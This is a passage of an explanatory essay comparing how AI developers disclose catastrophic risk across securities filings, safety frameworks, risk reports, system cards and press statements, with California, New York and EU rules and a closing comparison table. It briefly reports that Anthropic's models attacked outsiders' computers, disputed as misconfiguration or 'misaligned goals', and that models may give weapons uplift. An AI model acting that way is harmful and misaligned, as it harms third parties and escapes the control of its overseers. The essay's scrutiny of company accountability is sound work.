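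A lawsuit over the omission would probably fail anyway, because Anthropic had described the gap in public ten weeks before it filed, The Next Web had reported it in detail, and no known harm had followed. The episode is more useful for showing what each document is for. The company took about four months to tell the public about a fault it had fixed in April, which is slow. But the risk report explained the cause, the scale and the search for misuse, while a risk factor would have had room for only a sentence or two.

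Voluntary disclosure also depends on the company. Anthropic says it publishes failures in its safeguards partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors that published nothing may have had filters that worked, or may never have checked them.

### Do companies keep to their frameworks?

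*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting the files that contain a model's weights. The scores were based only on what the companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores show.

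Developers have also failed to keep promises about individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations have some merit, but each company decided for itself when its promise applied.

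Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, which is a more serious problem. OpenAI's April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely, and it lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. In February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the new version abandoned Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

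Dario Amodei replied to Calvin publicly, defending the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that he said had cost the company a lot of money, including strong biological filters and support for California's AI law. His defence is partly reasonable, since a company that wrote its rules in 2023 could not have foreseen the models of 2026. But if a company can drop a promise when it becomes expensive, outsiders can learn little from that promise about what the company will do under pressure.

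The August report contains the best example. Anthropic used to set its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for experts who are hard to find. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in the same report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to defend a claim that they did not meet the old one.

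Mowshowitz considers the new definition reasonable for the main danger but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help. He says he takes such frameworks seriously but no longer literally. Anthropic disclosed the change near the start of its report. The prospectus warned of "meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons, but none of the quoted passages explains that the company had recently changed the threshold that such assistance might have crossed.

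Companies rarely delete old warnings from their securities filings. A safety framework that changes is therefore better evidence of what insiders believe than a risk factor that never does, provided the old versions remain available. Anthropic's changelog lists and dates five versions of its framework between September 2023 and February 2026.

Press statements change fastest. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained its models' attacks on outsiders' computers better than "misaligned goals" did. It later retreated from that claim, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Press reports can still highlight information that is hard to find in the formal documents. When Anthropic published the August report, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would keep Model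 2 to itself but was not slowing development broadly. Interviews also contain executives' probability estimates, which appear in neither the filings nor the ratings.

### Are these documents still voluntary?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

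The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or an S-1. The law counts enormous damage to property as catastrophic, but not a fall in the value of shares, which is the kind of loss securities law addresses.

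Enforcement is much weaker than under securities law. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. No company appears to have paid a penalty yet. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

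That dispute gives every developer a reason to make its framework vaguer. Anthropic has gone further and written a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy the law, alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the new document weaker and says it has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this too as flexibility. If Calvin is right, making frameworks enforceable has caused the leading safety-minded developer to promise the state less than it promises the public.

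New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue them for making false statements or failing to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

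The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the European Commission their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine for a company with Alphabet's 2025 revenue would be roughly $12 billion.

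The public sees little of this material because the code only requires developers to publish summaries, and only when publication is necessary to deal with the risk. The most candid description of a frontier model may therefore be available only to EU officials.

A federal law could override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress does not appear to have overridden them by early December 2026. According to Mowshowitz, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, and was not clearly better than passing no bill.

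### What going public changes

Investors could already sue Anthropic under Rule 10b-5 over its voluntary documents before it listed its shares, but the threat is now more serious. When shares trade every day and the price falls after bad news, lawyers can measure the loss and have thousands of potential clients.

The drug maker Carter-Wallace advertised an epilepsy drug in medical journals, and in 1998 a federal appeals court held that such technical advertisements could mislead investors, because analysts may read them when they value the company. A court could use the same reasoning to reject a developer's argument that nobody buys shares because of a system card. The Carter-Wallace shareholders later lost because they couldn't show that the company had meant to deceive anyone or had been reckless. Shareholders suing over a risk report would face the same obstacle, and a company can usually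 show that it believed its own rating.

The law on opinions may even encourage detail, because a company that publishes its reasoning, its doubts and an outside critic's objections is harder to sue over a rating of "low" than one that publishes only the rating. By this reasoning, Anthropic's lawyers should favor publishing the full 186-page document.

The pressure to disclose less after a listing is at least as strong. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its missing filters, and no investor could have sued it merely for keeping quiet. After a listing, each such disclosure could lower the share price and become the basis of an investor lawsuit. Lawyers will ask why the company needs to publish it. They may also attach standard warnings to any forecast, because the safe harbour also covers forecasts that listed companies make outside their filings.

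There is little evidence from the other developers. Alphabet, public since 2004, has published less about its own failures than Anthropic did as a private company, though it did report that Gemini had reached an early-warning level for weapons. Anthropic had a commercial reason to seem open, because it was marketing itself as the careful developer. It continued to publish while preparing to go public, releasing the August report about ten weeks after submitting its confidential draft to the SEC.

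The next risk report will be the first that Anthropic publishes as a listed company. If it again includes a failure that nobody outside the company knew about, a critical review and an admission that senior staff disagreed, fear of shareholders will seem less important to what the company discloses. The most likely changes are fewer voluntary admissions and more careful wording about dangers that are already public.

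| Document | Detail on catastrophic risk | Timeliness | Liability | Outside checking | Incentive to exaggerate or play down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Usually little, though Anthropic's S-1 has much more; no ratings or test scores | Yearly or quarterly; within days during a share sale | Highest, especially for a prospectus | SEC staff and underwriters, who don't test models | List many dangers but avoid saying how likely they are |
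| Safety frameworks | Thresholds and planned safeguards, but few results | Whenever the company revises them | State penalties and EU fines; Rule 10b-5 | Regulators and watchdog groups | Sound strict while keeping room to manoeuvre |
| Risk reports | Most detailed: ratings, reasons, failures and limitations | Every three to six months at Anthropic; about a month old when published | California's ban on misleading statements; Rule 10b-5 | METR, subject to redactions and sometimes a veto | Play down risks that would justify slowing development; seem candid |
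| System cards | Test results for one model | Usually on release, sometimes late; may miss models used only internally | As for risk reports | Outside testers for some models | Play down dangers that could delay a release; show off abilities |
| Press statements | Uneven, but the main source of executives' probabilities | Immediate | Rule 10b-5 for specific claims; vague ones are usually safe | Journalists and critics | Either, depending on the audience |
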